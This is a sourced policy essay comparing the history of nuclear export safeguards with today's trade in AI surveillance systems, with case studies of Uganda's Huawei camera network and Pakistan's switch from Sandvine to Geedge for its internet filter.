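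The conditions concerned *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections that show whether a country has diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The inspectors mostly come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. A reactor's owner cannot make a bomb without either an enrichment plant, which can make uranium suitable for weapons, or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Exporters therefore had to decide whether to sell those plants, and how much of its nuclear industry a buyer had to open to inspectors.

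Safeguards mainly protect people outside the buying country, so they resemble model-safety norms more than rights norms. They also protect the suppliers, which do not want to face another nuclear-armed state.

### Selling to India

A supplier may relax safeguards because it expects a rival to do so. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that a supplier known for enforcing safeguards risks losing contracts to one that cares less about them. The buyer does not need to hold an auction to create this pressure, because every supplier knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

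The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself, but Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could also build reactors and were willing to sell them. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered countries nuclear assistance if they renounced nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon launched its own version. Both governments hoped that by selling the technology themselves they could influence how buyers used it.

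India used competition among suppliers to get better terms. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic energy commission, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later told the Americans how much the Soviet Union could provide, to get them to match it. India also played France and Britain, both American allies, off against each other. France had proposed a research reactor that the French atomic energy commission would control, but Britain offered a better design and gave India more control.

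India refused to put imported facilities under international safeguards and made separate arrangements with each supplier. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reports that Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor without any safeguards, partly because the sale preceded the IAEA.

Some suppliers tried to coordinate in the 1960s, but France insisted on deciding case by case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from 1970, required safeguards on exports of nuclear material and equipment but did not mention technology as such, and France, India and Pakistan had not joined it. A committee of treaty members drew up a list of items that should trigger safeguards. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) records that in March 1974 American officials warned that suppliers might ignore the list if they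 expected France to undercut them. The bargaining model predicts that suppliers will be less likely to keep to shared conditions when they expect a rival to undercut them.

### The Indian test and the Brazilian contract

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and reprocessing technology of American origin. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. He told State Department staff that other countries should share responsibility for policing the nuclear trade, because any new nuclear power would threaten fifty of them before it threatened the United States.

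Another sale made the matter urgent. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply nuclear technology to Brazil, which wanted the full range of facilities, including reprocessing. American officials thought the deal's safeguards were too loose. In *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra (2021) found that West Germany wanted to boost its nuclear industry and strengthen its governing coalition.

The American position reflected self-interest as well as principle. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, a history of Kissinger's dealings with Brazil, reports that he was willing to let Brazil master the fuel cycle in return for new commitments. Brazil was an important Cold War ally, and American companies wanted its business. Stone found similar favouritism in the IMF's treatment of countries that mattered to its main shareholders.

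Two years later, West Germany and Brazil were still resisting American requests to change the contract, according to the CIA's *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale* (1977). By then the Soviet Union was also pressing West Germany.

### The London talks

The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to secret talks in London. By December 1974 the British, Canadians and Soviets had agreed to come. West Germany would attend only if France did, and American officials thought Japan would do the same. France worried about appearing to join a cartel of nuclear "haves". Kissinger persuaded it to take part in April 1975 by promising that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The last promise exempted the Brazilian sale from the new rules.

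The resulting group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, settled its first guidelines in November 1975. Suppliers would require IAEA safeguards on listed items, physical protection for nuclear material and a promise not to use the exports for nuclear explosions. They would also show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and a buyer would need the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 percent. The guidelines had no force in international law, and each government applied them through its own export policy.

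The hardest dispute was over *full-scope safeguards*, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones. Without them, a country can accept inspectors at a foreign reactor while building a weapon with its own equipment. Canada demanded full-scope safeguards, but France refused because they would impose the obligations of a treaty it had declined to sign. Stewart reports that Britain counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and expected two more to follow if France agreed. France's refusal therefore determined how strict the common rule could be.

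France still accepted much of what was proposed. French officials told the British that they wanted to harmonise the rules so that no supplier would weaken them for commercial advantage. A seller that already wants some safeguards gains from such an agreement, because it can insist on them without losing the order to a less strict rival.

The countries buying reactors had no say in the guidelines. In November 1975 the group discussed admitting some of them, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. Under the guidelines, a buyer could no longer avoid the common conditions by turning to a rival supplier in the group. Developing countries had reason to resent this, even if they did not want a bomb.

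The Soviet Union had few sales to give up by participating, because it was not yet a major exporter and had followed non-proliferation norms in its own nuclear dealings. The suppliers most likely to undercut the United States were France and West Germany, both American allies, and France also depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium.

### Years without a meeting

The full group met in September 1977 and not again until March 1991. France opposed further meetings, and the new Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing. The United States persuaded France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but Pakistan pursued enrichment instead, buying parts with ordinary industrial uses that the guidelines didn't cover.

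One such part was the inverter, a device that controls the power supply to electric motors and, in some versions, to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain learned of Pakistan's interest in inverters as early as 1976. Because there was no group it could convene, it had to ask other governments one at a time to block the sales. British officials hesitated to approach the Soviet Union because they feared that Moscow might use the matter to draw Pakistan closer. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Cold War rivalry had done little to hinder the original guidelines, but it made this loophole harder to close.

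The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France decided that year to join the NPT, which removed its main objection to full-scope safeguards, and in April 1992 the group agreed to require them for significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons. It also agreed controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Several suppliers, including the United States and Germany, already required full-scope safeguards, so the agreement partly extended existing national rules to the rest of the group.

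### Does rivalry decide how strict the rules are?

Gheorghe's theory is that more competition among suppliers leads them to require weaker safeguards, unless the great powers organise them into a cartel. A single dominant power can do this most easily. Several great powers find it harder to coordinate, especially when they are intense rivals, so their rivalry weakens safeguards by preventing a cartel.

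To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten countries that had built nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, before the cartel existed, two between 1975 and 1990, and only North Korea after that. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after the cartel formed.

South Korea's case shows more directly how suppliers could limit a buyer's options. In the mid-1970s it sought a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. France promised the United States that it would withdraw its offer if compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. However, much of this pressure was bilateral and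 began before the suppliers had settled their guidelines, so the cartel was not the only cause.

In 1978 a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for handling spent fuel, offering a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. France and the United States both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group's minimum safeguards did not stop suppliers from competing over any stricter requirements.

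Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks that the growth of treaties and other non-proliferation institutions explains the decline in risky sales more easily than changes in the balance of power. Early also suggests that suppliers learned from experience. They sold freely in the 1950s because they did not yet know which technology was safe to share, and India's case later showed them. Both explanations predict much the same decline as Gheorghe's theory. The theory differs in predicting a sharp rise in proliferation as more great powers compete, which had not yet been observed when Early wrote.

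Gheorghe calls the group "highly effective" from 1975, but according to Stewart's history, for most of the next 15 years it did not meet in full or require full-scope safeguards. Because Gheorghe counts sales of whole facilities rather than parts, the fall in sales doesn't show how many buyers assembled a plant from components, as Pakistan did.

The state of great-power relations may matter less than the theory implies. Gheorghe treats 1975 to 1990 as a single period of mild rivalry, although the early 1980s were tense. But Gheorghe also quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs as saying that the superpowers cooperated on nuclear trade controls throughout the Cold War. Their shared fear of more states getting nuclear weapons seems to have persisted despite considerable hostility over other issues.

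### Exceptions for friends and customers

The suppliers made their most damaging exception when the United States had no equal in power. In 2008 they exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, even though India had never joined the NPT and its nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The National Security Archive says the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". Under Gheorghe's theory, the rules should have been strictest in that period. But a dominant power can also use its influence to get an exception for a country it wants as a partner, and the United States had negotiated its own nuclear agreement with India two years earlier.

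The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 looks more like the result of competition. Talks had stalled for years because the United States wanted Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to more sites and information, and to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The final text requires neither, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Saudi Arabia had sought reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it had long presented China and Russia as alternatives to the United States. Gheorghe predicted in 2019 that the United States would probably cut corners if China offered Saudi Arabia easier terms.

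Yet Russia and China may not have been offering what the United States conceded. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) warns that they could now abandon their restraint and offer enrichment and reprocessing to partners. If they had been holding back, Saudi Arabia's alternative to an American deal was probably a reactor without an enrichment plant. The United States may therefore have conceded more than it needed to, perhaps because it also wanted American companies to be Saudi Arabia's preferred suppliers.

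The agreement does limit enrichment to just under 20 percent and provide for extra inspections, though only at sites used for joint activities. Since 2011, the suppliers' guidelines have called for the Additional Protocol before any sale of enrichment technology, but they allow other safeguards approved by the IAEA's board in the meantime. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump also made approval depend on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. So the United States was still willing to impose a demanding condition, but it chose a diplomatic one. Congress was reviewing the agreement in September 2026.

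### Which conditions AI suppliers share

The nuclear suppliers were able to agree partly because there were few of them and they all feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, and inspectors can measure the material that passes through them. The IAEA already employed such inspectors, so the suppliers did not have to trust each other's reports about a buyer.

OpenAI has called for "something like" the IAEA for AI, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, which also cites chip export controls as an example of how nuclear methods might carry over. Advanced chips share some of the features that make reactors easier to control, since few companies make them and a seller can record where they go. But a trained model is software, and once its weights are public, anyone can copy them without asking a supplier. Suppliers could agree to inspect every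 large data centre and still have no control over copies running elsewhere.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so comparing it to nuclear technology inflates hopes of controlling the spread of models and puts too much emphasis on weapons. Nuclear suppliers faced this problem on a small scale with inverters, which they could not ban without hurting ordinary trade. Most trade in AI raises the same problem. Inspectors can check for missing plutonium, but a criminal may be able to use the same model as a hospital without physically altering it.

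The United States and China have begun to discuss AI guardrails, so some shared fear may exist. But the countries that most needed persuading in 1975 were American allies, whom Washington could pressure or compensate. In AI, the main competing suppliers are the United States and China, and neither has that kind of leverage over the other.

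## Who sells surveillance systems and which governments buy them

Companies in at least 36 countries sell AI surveillance systems abroad. By contrast, seven governments could agree on the first rules for nuclear exports partly because so few countries sold reactors. A typical large purchase is a *safe-city system*, a police network that connects street cameras to a command centre and to software that can recognise faces and number plates. The norms at stake mostly concern rights, such as rules on who may search the footage and why.

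American politicians often describe Chinese surveillance systems as exported authoritarianism. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens 2020) quotes Representative Adam Schiff, who told a 2019 hearing that the technology gives other countries the means to copy Beijing's model of control. Sales records partly support this claim, because Chinese companies sell relatively more to less democratic governments, especially in years of unrest. The records don't show that the purchases made those governments more repressive. American systems have also gone to governments whose elections were getting worse.

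### Counting the buyers

In a 2019 index published by the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, so at least 20 countries had systems from both. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries. Japan's NEC, the largest supplier from outside China, supplied 14, and IBM supplied 11.

Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, who worked mainly from news reports and company documents. They recorded only whether a country had surveillance technology, not how much it had or whether its use was lawful. A country with one face recognition system therefore counted as much as a country with a national network.

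By this measure, advanced democracies were the most likely to use AI surveillance. About 51 percent of them had it, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies, and Feldstein concluded that a country's type of government was a poor predictor of use. Military spending was a better predictor. Of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets, 40 had AI surveillance, though this probably reflects wealth as well as concern about security.

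Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* raised the count to 97 of 179 countries. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the update added a category for social media surveillance. Of the 97 countries, 52 were democracies (Feldstein, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, 2022).

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted nearly 900 training courses that China gave to police and security forces from at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The Strauss Center reported in June 2026 that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements since 2006. This contact may influence how officers use a camera network, but a count of courses doesn't show what they learned or did afterwards.

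### What the trade records show

The most detailed sales data come from Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, whose April 2025 version covers 2008 to 2021. The four economists started from the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography. A program extracted the seller, buyer, year and product from each source, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an international deal.

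The team then applied the same procedure to the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's sources, and to 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a financial database. This produced 1,636 deals with buyers in 136 countries. To see how many deals the program missed, the team read all 206 sources it had rejected when looking for Google's deals and found two real ones. The data include sales to private companies because many of these buyers are subcontractors for governments.

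China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or 15 percent of the total. The United States had 215, so more than 70 percent of the deals came from other exporters. In smart-city systems, Germany was second with 124 deals, behind China with 158. The number of deals is only a rough guide to the size of the trade. Beraja and colleagues know the price of about 5 percent of the deals, and the median price among those was about $22 million for both Chinese and other sellers.

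Large exporters sell a lot of most goods, so the economists compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, chosen to cover fields such as robotics and genomics. Because trade statistics have no category for AI, the economists looked only at whether one country sold anything of a given kind to another, and adjusted for the size of both economies and the distance between them.

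China was about as likely as the average country to sell the other advanced goods to a given buyer, but its lead over the average country was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for those goods. This figure overstates China's advantage because most countries export no surveillance AI. Compared directly with the United States, China had a relative advantage of 17 points.

Beraja and colleagues then divided the buyers into mature democracies and a group of weak democracies and autocracies, using a standard score for political institutions. After the adjustments, a country in the less democratic group is about 4 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy a given kind of advanced technology from a given seller. For surveillance AI, the gap almost disappears. So less democratic countries buy more surveillance AI than their other purchases would suggest, but they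 don't buy more of it than democracies do. Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made 18 deals and the average country in the other group made between eight and nine.

China's own surveillance AI exports lean much more strongly towards the less democratic group. Less democratic countries were 22 percentage points more likely than more democratic ones to buy surveillance AI from China, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. China sells other advanced goods to both groups about equally. Even so, only about a quarter of the average less democratic country's deals were with Chinese companies.

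Beraja and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 2023 version that imports from the United States showed no such political bias. The 2025 abstract omits this finding, but the body of the paper still reports that American exports have a bias of about minus 1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they compared the two exporters directly, China's bias was about 32 points higher.

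The contrast between China and the United States therefore still stands. Some other exporters may share China's bias, since Beraja and colleagues say only that "most" lack it, but China's is the largest they estimate. American companies may also keep quiet about sales to autocracies, which would exaggerate the contrast, though Beraja and colleagues reply that these companies do announce such sales, including one to Kuwait. They also got similar results when they excluded the United States from the comparison between China and other exporters, but that check can't show how China compares with the United States.

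These results are consistent with Feldstein's. Rich democracies buy a lot of technology, so many of them appear in a simple count of users. The political bias in Chinese sales appears after accounting for the buyer's wealth and its other purchases from China.

### Unrest, elections and the question of cause

Governments facing protests have an obvious use for facial recognition cameras. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest using a database of news events that covers protests and violence as well as threats, demands and statements of disapproval. When unrest in a less democratic country rose by one standard deviation, the chance that the country made a deal for Chinese surveillance AI in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The lowest of these estimates is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the others only just are.

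The economists ran several comparisons to rule out other explanations. Purchases did not rise before the unrest or stay high afterwards. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies, or for American surveillance AI, other advanced goods or Chinese investment in infrastructure. Chinese arms sales did rise in years of unrest, which fits the idea that governments were buying tools of control.

Beraja and colleagues take this as evidence that unrest leads governments to buy surveillance AI. That is plausible, but yearly data can't show which came first when unrest and a purchase fall in the same year. Contracts for large camera networks also take time to negotiate, so some governments that signed in a year of protests must have begun talks earlier. They may have expected unrest, or their plans to tighten control may have helped cause it.

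The link with declining institutions is harder to interpret. For 46 weak democracies and autocracies, the economists compared the quality of elections at the start and end of the period, using an index that covers factors such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. In countries with one standard deviation more Chinese deals in years of high unrest, the index fell by 0.53 to 0.70 points more. This is a large difference, roughly equal to the index's standard deviation among less democratic countries (about 0.6).

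But a ruler who has decided to stay in power may buy cameras and harass the opposition as parts of the same plan. In that case, the elections would have got worse even without the cameras. Beraja and colleagues accept that the imports and the decline may both result from a move towards greater political control. Their data also record only that a company announced a deal, not whether the police used the system or whom they watched.

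When the economists repeated the test with surveillance AI from the United States, sales were associated with a fall of 0.54 to 0.68 points in the index. This estimate is less precise and isn't statistically significant at the usual level, but it is about as large as the one for Chinese sales. Any argument from this association that Chinese cameras damage elections would therefore apply nearly as well to American ones. A more likely explanation is that governments that are tightening control buy from whoever will sell to them.

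Beraja and colleagues also found that only one of the 21 countries with above-median Chinese imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. They caution that the sample is small, and two or three different outcomes would have changed the result.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, comes closer to a causal test. It uses generalised synthetic controls, which draw on data from countries that received no Huawei technology to estimate what would have happened in a recipient country without it. The paper finds that the technology's effect on digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the targeting of people for what they post online depends on the political institutions a country already had.

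Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the study, concludes that the transfers help dictators control their citizens more efficiently, and describes democratic institutions as resilient. The data cover 153 projects, almost all in communications technology, in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. The study is better evidence of harm than the trade data, but camera systems could have different effects from the networks it mostly covers.

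### Crime, loans and local officials

Research on surveillance exports often concentrates on what China wants. Jili (2023) argues in *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* that this neglects the local reasons for buying. Greitens and a research team tried to measure both by compiling a dataset of Chinese police platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. The dataset excludes cities that had only bought Chinese cameras.

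Countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt these platforms. The level of democracy was only weakly related to adoption. This seems to conflict with the bias that Beraja and colleagues found, but much of the difference may arise because they adjusted for the size of the buyer's economy and compared surveillance AI with other Chinese exports.

City and regional officials often decide whether to buy surveillance systems, and they tend to care more about reducing murders and attracting investment than about the rivalry between the United States and China. Huawei adapts its marketing to buyers' concerns. According to Greitens, it stresses crime to Latin American buyers, extremism to Middle Eastern ones, and data management and environmental protection to European ones.

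During President Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the Philippine government agreed to a network of 12,000 surveillance cameras, with Huawei as a partner. The network was supposed to cut crime by 15 percent and improve police response times by 25 percent. It would cost close to $400 million, and a Chinese state bank would lend about 94 percent of that. IBM, an American company, already had smart-city projects in three other Philippine cities.

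Philippine legislators asked whether Huawei might have to hand data to the Chinese government. The interior secretary replied that Filipinos would manage all the data. In Malta, citizens objected to face recognition, and American officials raised concerns about China similar to those in the Philippines. The project's director promised that the data would stay in Malta and that Huawei would have no direct access to it.

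The rivalry may therefore have helped produce promises about foreign access, which are useful but mainly protect the data from China. A promise that only Filipinos will handle the footage does not limit what the Philippine police do with it. Greitens found no systematic public information on how many safe-city agreements contain even this kind of protection.

African governments now spend enough on surveillance systems that financing matters a great deal. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* is an interview with Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a 2026 report for the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre. Wakabi puts spending on Chinese-built systems at more than $2 billion in 11 countries. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million.

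Context's *The rise of surveillance tech in Africa* reports an estimate from an earlier IDS study, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, 2023), that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia spend more than $1 billion a year on surveillance technology. That study also covered phone and internet interception, social media monitoring and biometric identity systems, from suppliers in many countries. The 2026 figure covers only the surveillance of public spaces, so the two figures can't be compared to measure growth.

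According to Wakabi, Chinese companies are the main suppliers and financiers in the 11 countries, although Israeli, South Korean and American firms also sell there. The report set out to map Chinese systems, so it is not a neutral measure of market share. The companies usually offer cameras, software, training and technical support together, and Chinese state-linked banks often lend the money. CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* adds that these soft loans require the borrower to buy from suppliers such as Hikvision, Huawei and ZTE.

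Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Finance could still have an effect, because a country that receives little aid overall can get a cheap loan for one camera network, and the loan may determine which company wins the contract. The loan also makes the system affordable now but leaves the country dependent on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades.

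The political explanation can still hold, because a president who wants to watch opponents is also a source of local demand, and can truthfully tell voters that the cameras are for catching thieves. Wakabi notes that Senegal and Zambia invested heavily in surveillance despite relatively low threats from terrorism, and that Mozambique reportedly placed cameras in opposition areas. The weak part of the exported-authoritarianism argument is the assumption that China has to supply the motive, since many buyers already have one.

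### Uganda's cameras, from loan to use

Uganda's safe-city system began with concern about violent crime. In late 2018, parliament approved a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a commercial bank based in London, for a national camera network, according to *Surveillance State* by the Ugandan digital rights group Unwanted Witness. A British bank thus agreed to finance most of a Chinese system, although Feldstein had named Uganda among the countries where Chinese soft loans helped to sell surveillance equipment.

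Huawei supplied the cameras and face recognition software for Uganda's CCTV system. Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei* puts the contract at $126 million, so the loan would have covered about four fifths of it. The largest opposition party at the time, the Forum for Democratic Change, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". An election was due in 2021, and President Yoweri Museveni had been in power since 1986.

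Parliament's vote legally authorized borrowing for the purchase, but Unwanted Witness described it as an endorsement of unregulated surveillance. Wakabi says that none of the 11 countries in the 2026 report, including Uganda, has a legal framework that can balance security with fundamental rights. Parliaments and other oversight bodies rarely learn how the systems work, how long the police keep the data or who can see it. A Ugandan who suspects that the police have misused the footage would therefore struggle to prove it.

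In the best-known allegation of misuse, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials spy on an opposition politician, whom the police then arrested with dozens of supporters. Huawei called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). The reported spying involved the politician's private communications, so even if it happened as described, it is not evidence about how the police used the street cameras.

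The IDS research contains more direct evidence about the cameras. Wakabi says the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition surveillance to identify activists, opposition leaders and protesters, and keep monitoring them after protests end. Activists respond by staying away from demonstrations or censoring themselves. Wakabi runs a digital rights campaign group and may be inclined to look for abuses, but the secrecy of these systems makes it hard for anyone to document their use fully.

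The cameras are also part of a larger identification system. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance* describes compulsory biometric registration of SIM cards, which the government has linked to the national identity card. If the police can search these records together, they could use a face in a crowd to find a person's name and phone number. Concern about this grew before the 2026 elections.

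Wakabi says there is no compelling evidence that the system reduced crime in any of the 11 countries. Huawei has an older system in Nairobi with at least 1,800 cameras, and the Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* reports the company's statement that crime in the region fell by 46 percent. But this figure comes from the seller, and a fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras worked unless it is compared with the change in similar places that had no cameras.

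Greitens judged in 2020 that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance systems outside China was "thin to nonexistent". She also noted that a system can reduce ordinary crime and still help the police repress the opposition. Evidence that Uganda's cameras catch more thieves would therefore not weaken the case for a warrant rule.

### Whether export controls changed what governments could buy

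Some supplier governments and companies have restricted sales on human rights grounds, but there is little sign that this has made surveillance systems scarce. The United States sanctioned Hikvision and Dahua over their role in repression and mass detention in Xinjiang, in western China. But American sanctions do not stop an African government from buying Chinese cameras, and CMS still lists Hikvision among the suppliers paid with Chinese loans.

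Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data had also announced limits on their own sales. IBM refused to sell to some types of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to governments. Microsoft acted first, in 2018.

The difference between the two countries was already large before 2018, so these bans don't explain why American exports lack China's political bias. Up to 2017, American surveillance AI exports leaned towards mature democracies by about 23 percentage points, compared with other advanced goods. That lean disappears when the data are extended to 2021, so American sales apparently shifted towards less democratic buyers after the bans began. The other 20 companies could still sell to those buyers, and the data don't show how the three companies' bans affected their own sales.

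The effect of government licensing is harder to judge because the sales it prevents don't appear in counts of deals. In 2019, Feldstein thought democracies were doing too little to monitor and control their exports. Context reported in 2023 that surveillance technology from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel was still reaching Africa. Controls may have stopped some particularly abusive sales, but buyers evidently still had plenty of suppliers.

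The bargaining model suggests a further problem with controls that only one side adopts. If American companies leave a market, the Chinese supplier can ask for more, but it has no obvious reason to ask for a warrant rule. Citizens could end up with the same cameras at a higher price. But an American offer would help them only if it included better protections, and the evidence on American sales gives little reason to assume it would.

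Beraja and colleagues suggest regulating the trade as governments already regulate goods with both civilian and military uses, or products made with child labour. They add that countries must be able to commit credibly to enforcing the rules. Even an agreement between the United States and China would cover only about 28 percent of the recorded deals, and other exporters would have an incentive to take the customers those two countries turned away.

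Wakabi wants exporting states to attach safeguards to financing as well as to equipment. Britain could not have stopped Huawei from selling cameras to Uganda, but British regulators could in principle require a London bank to make a loan for such a purchase conditional on legal limits on the police. Uganda might still have borrowed from a Chinese bank, so the condition would have worked only if its leaders found the limits more acceptable than the Chinese bank's terms.

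## What happened to Pakistan's internet filter when a supplier left

When a supplier refuses to serve a repressive government, the government may buy from another. This happened in Pakistan in 2023, when the Canadian company Sandvine left and a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, took over the national internet filter. The new version was more powerful, but it also relied on American and French components, so joint controls by several governments might have achieved more than one company's exit.

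Most of the evidence comes from Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a year-long investigation with several newspapers and technical groups. The investigators used trade databases, court records, interviews and a large leak of Geedge's internal files. Trade data show who shipped equipment to whom, but not how the buyers used it. The leaked files are better evidence of what Geedge installed, because they include its own project records.

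### A filter and a phone-interception system

Pakistan's telecommunications regulator uses the filter, officially the Web Monitoring System, to block websites and social media. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that the filter can handle up to two million internet sessions at once. A separate interception system gives the armed forces and the Inter-Services Intelligence, Pakistan's main spy agency, access to phone calls, text messages and phone locations. Telecom companies must connect to it to get a licence. Amnesty International says the interception system can cover more than four million people at a time, or about 2 percent of the population. Both figures are maximum capacities, so the agencies may watch far fewer people.

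Pakistan's cybercrime and telecommunications laws give the authorities wide blocking powers. Interception is supposed to require a warrant under the Fair Trial Act, but according to Amnesty International, a 2024 court case revealed that the security agencies had been using the system without warrants. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Reassessing Corporate Due Diligence Standards in Dual-Use Technology Supply Chains* says they had not sought a warrant in over a decade. Since 2024, according to Amnesty, intelligence officers above a certain rank have not needed a warrant to use the system.

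One journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned the people he had phoned. He now goes months without speaking to his family, for fear of making them targets. His account shows how a belief in constant surveillance can silence people, though it doesn't establish which system the authorities used, or whether they used either.

The interception system's main suppliers were the German company Utimaco and Datafusion, based in the United Arab Emirates, rather than American or Chinese companies. Utimaco provided the software that sifts telecom companies' data, and Datafusion provided the monitoring centres where officials consult it. Amnesty found records of shipments from 2014 to 2024.

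### From Sandvine to Geedge

Sandvine appears in the trade data from 2017, the year the American investment firm Francisco Partners bought it. Sandvine shipped equipment to at least three Pakistani companies that had worked for the government. Amnesty dates the first version of the filter to 2018, but the Pakistani newspaper Dawn dates it to 2019.

Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny of its work there, and Geedge quickly replaced it, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). Geedge co-founder Fang Binxing is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Amnesty believes Geedge sells a commercial version of the firewall.

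Geedge avoided much of the usual cost of switching suppliers by reusing Sandvine's equipment at first. A Hamson, one of the Pakistani companies that had received Sandvine's shipments, helped install and maintain the new filter. An internal Geedge document from 8 December 2023 places the system at several telecom sites and records 650,000 entries for web addresses. Pakistan therefore had a replacement at least partly in place by the end of 2023, the year Sandvine left.

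Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, told The Globe and Mail that it didn't know of Geedge, and that any hardware Geedge had reused was off-the-shelf equipment with no special capability. If the hardware was that generic, Sandvine could withhold only its software and support, and Geedge had its own versions of both.

The new filter was also more capable. Amnesty reports that the regulator had wanted the first version to find "immoral" content automatically, but the technology wasn't good enough, so the filter mainly blocked sites. The second version can also identify who visited which website and block the VPNs people use to get around censorship.

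Sandvine's exit may not have caused the upgrade, since Pakistan might have wanted a better filter anyway and was apparently willing to pay for one. Media reports cited by Amnesty suggest that the government redirected five billion rupees, about $18 million, from a technology research fund in November 2023, but according to Dawn, the source of the project's funding is still unclear. The regulator never issued a public tender, so there is no record of which other companies might have bid or whether any offered safeguards.

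The change of supplier also created a new privacy risk. InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that analysed the leak, found that Geedge's employees in China manage its systems remotely. Geedge also shared data on its clients' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, InterSecLab found, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). A government that buys such a system to monitor its citizens may therefore also allow foreigners to monitor them.

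### Geedge's other customers

Hacktivists released the Geedge files on 11 September 2025, two days after Amnesty published its findings. Besides Pakistan, the files list Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and a foreign government identified only by a code as customers. Geedge also works with government agencies in three regions of China, including Xinjiang.

Myanmar's military government appears to have bought one of the largest systems. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* summarises research by the activist group Justice For Myanmar, which reports that Geedge equipment in 26 data centres monitors about 33.4 million users in real time. The group alleges that 13 telecom companies helped build the system.

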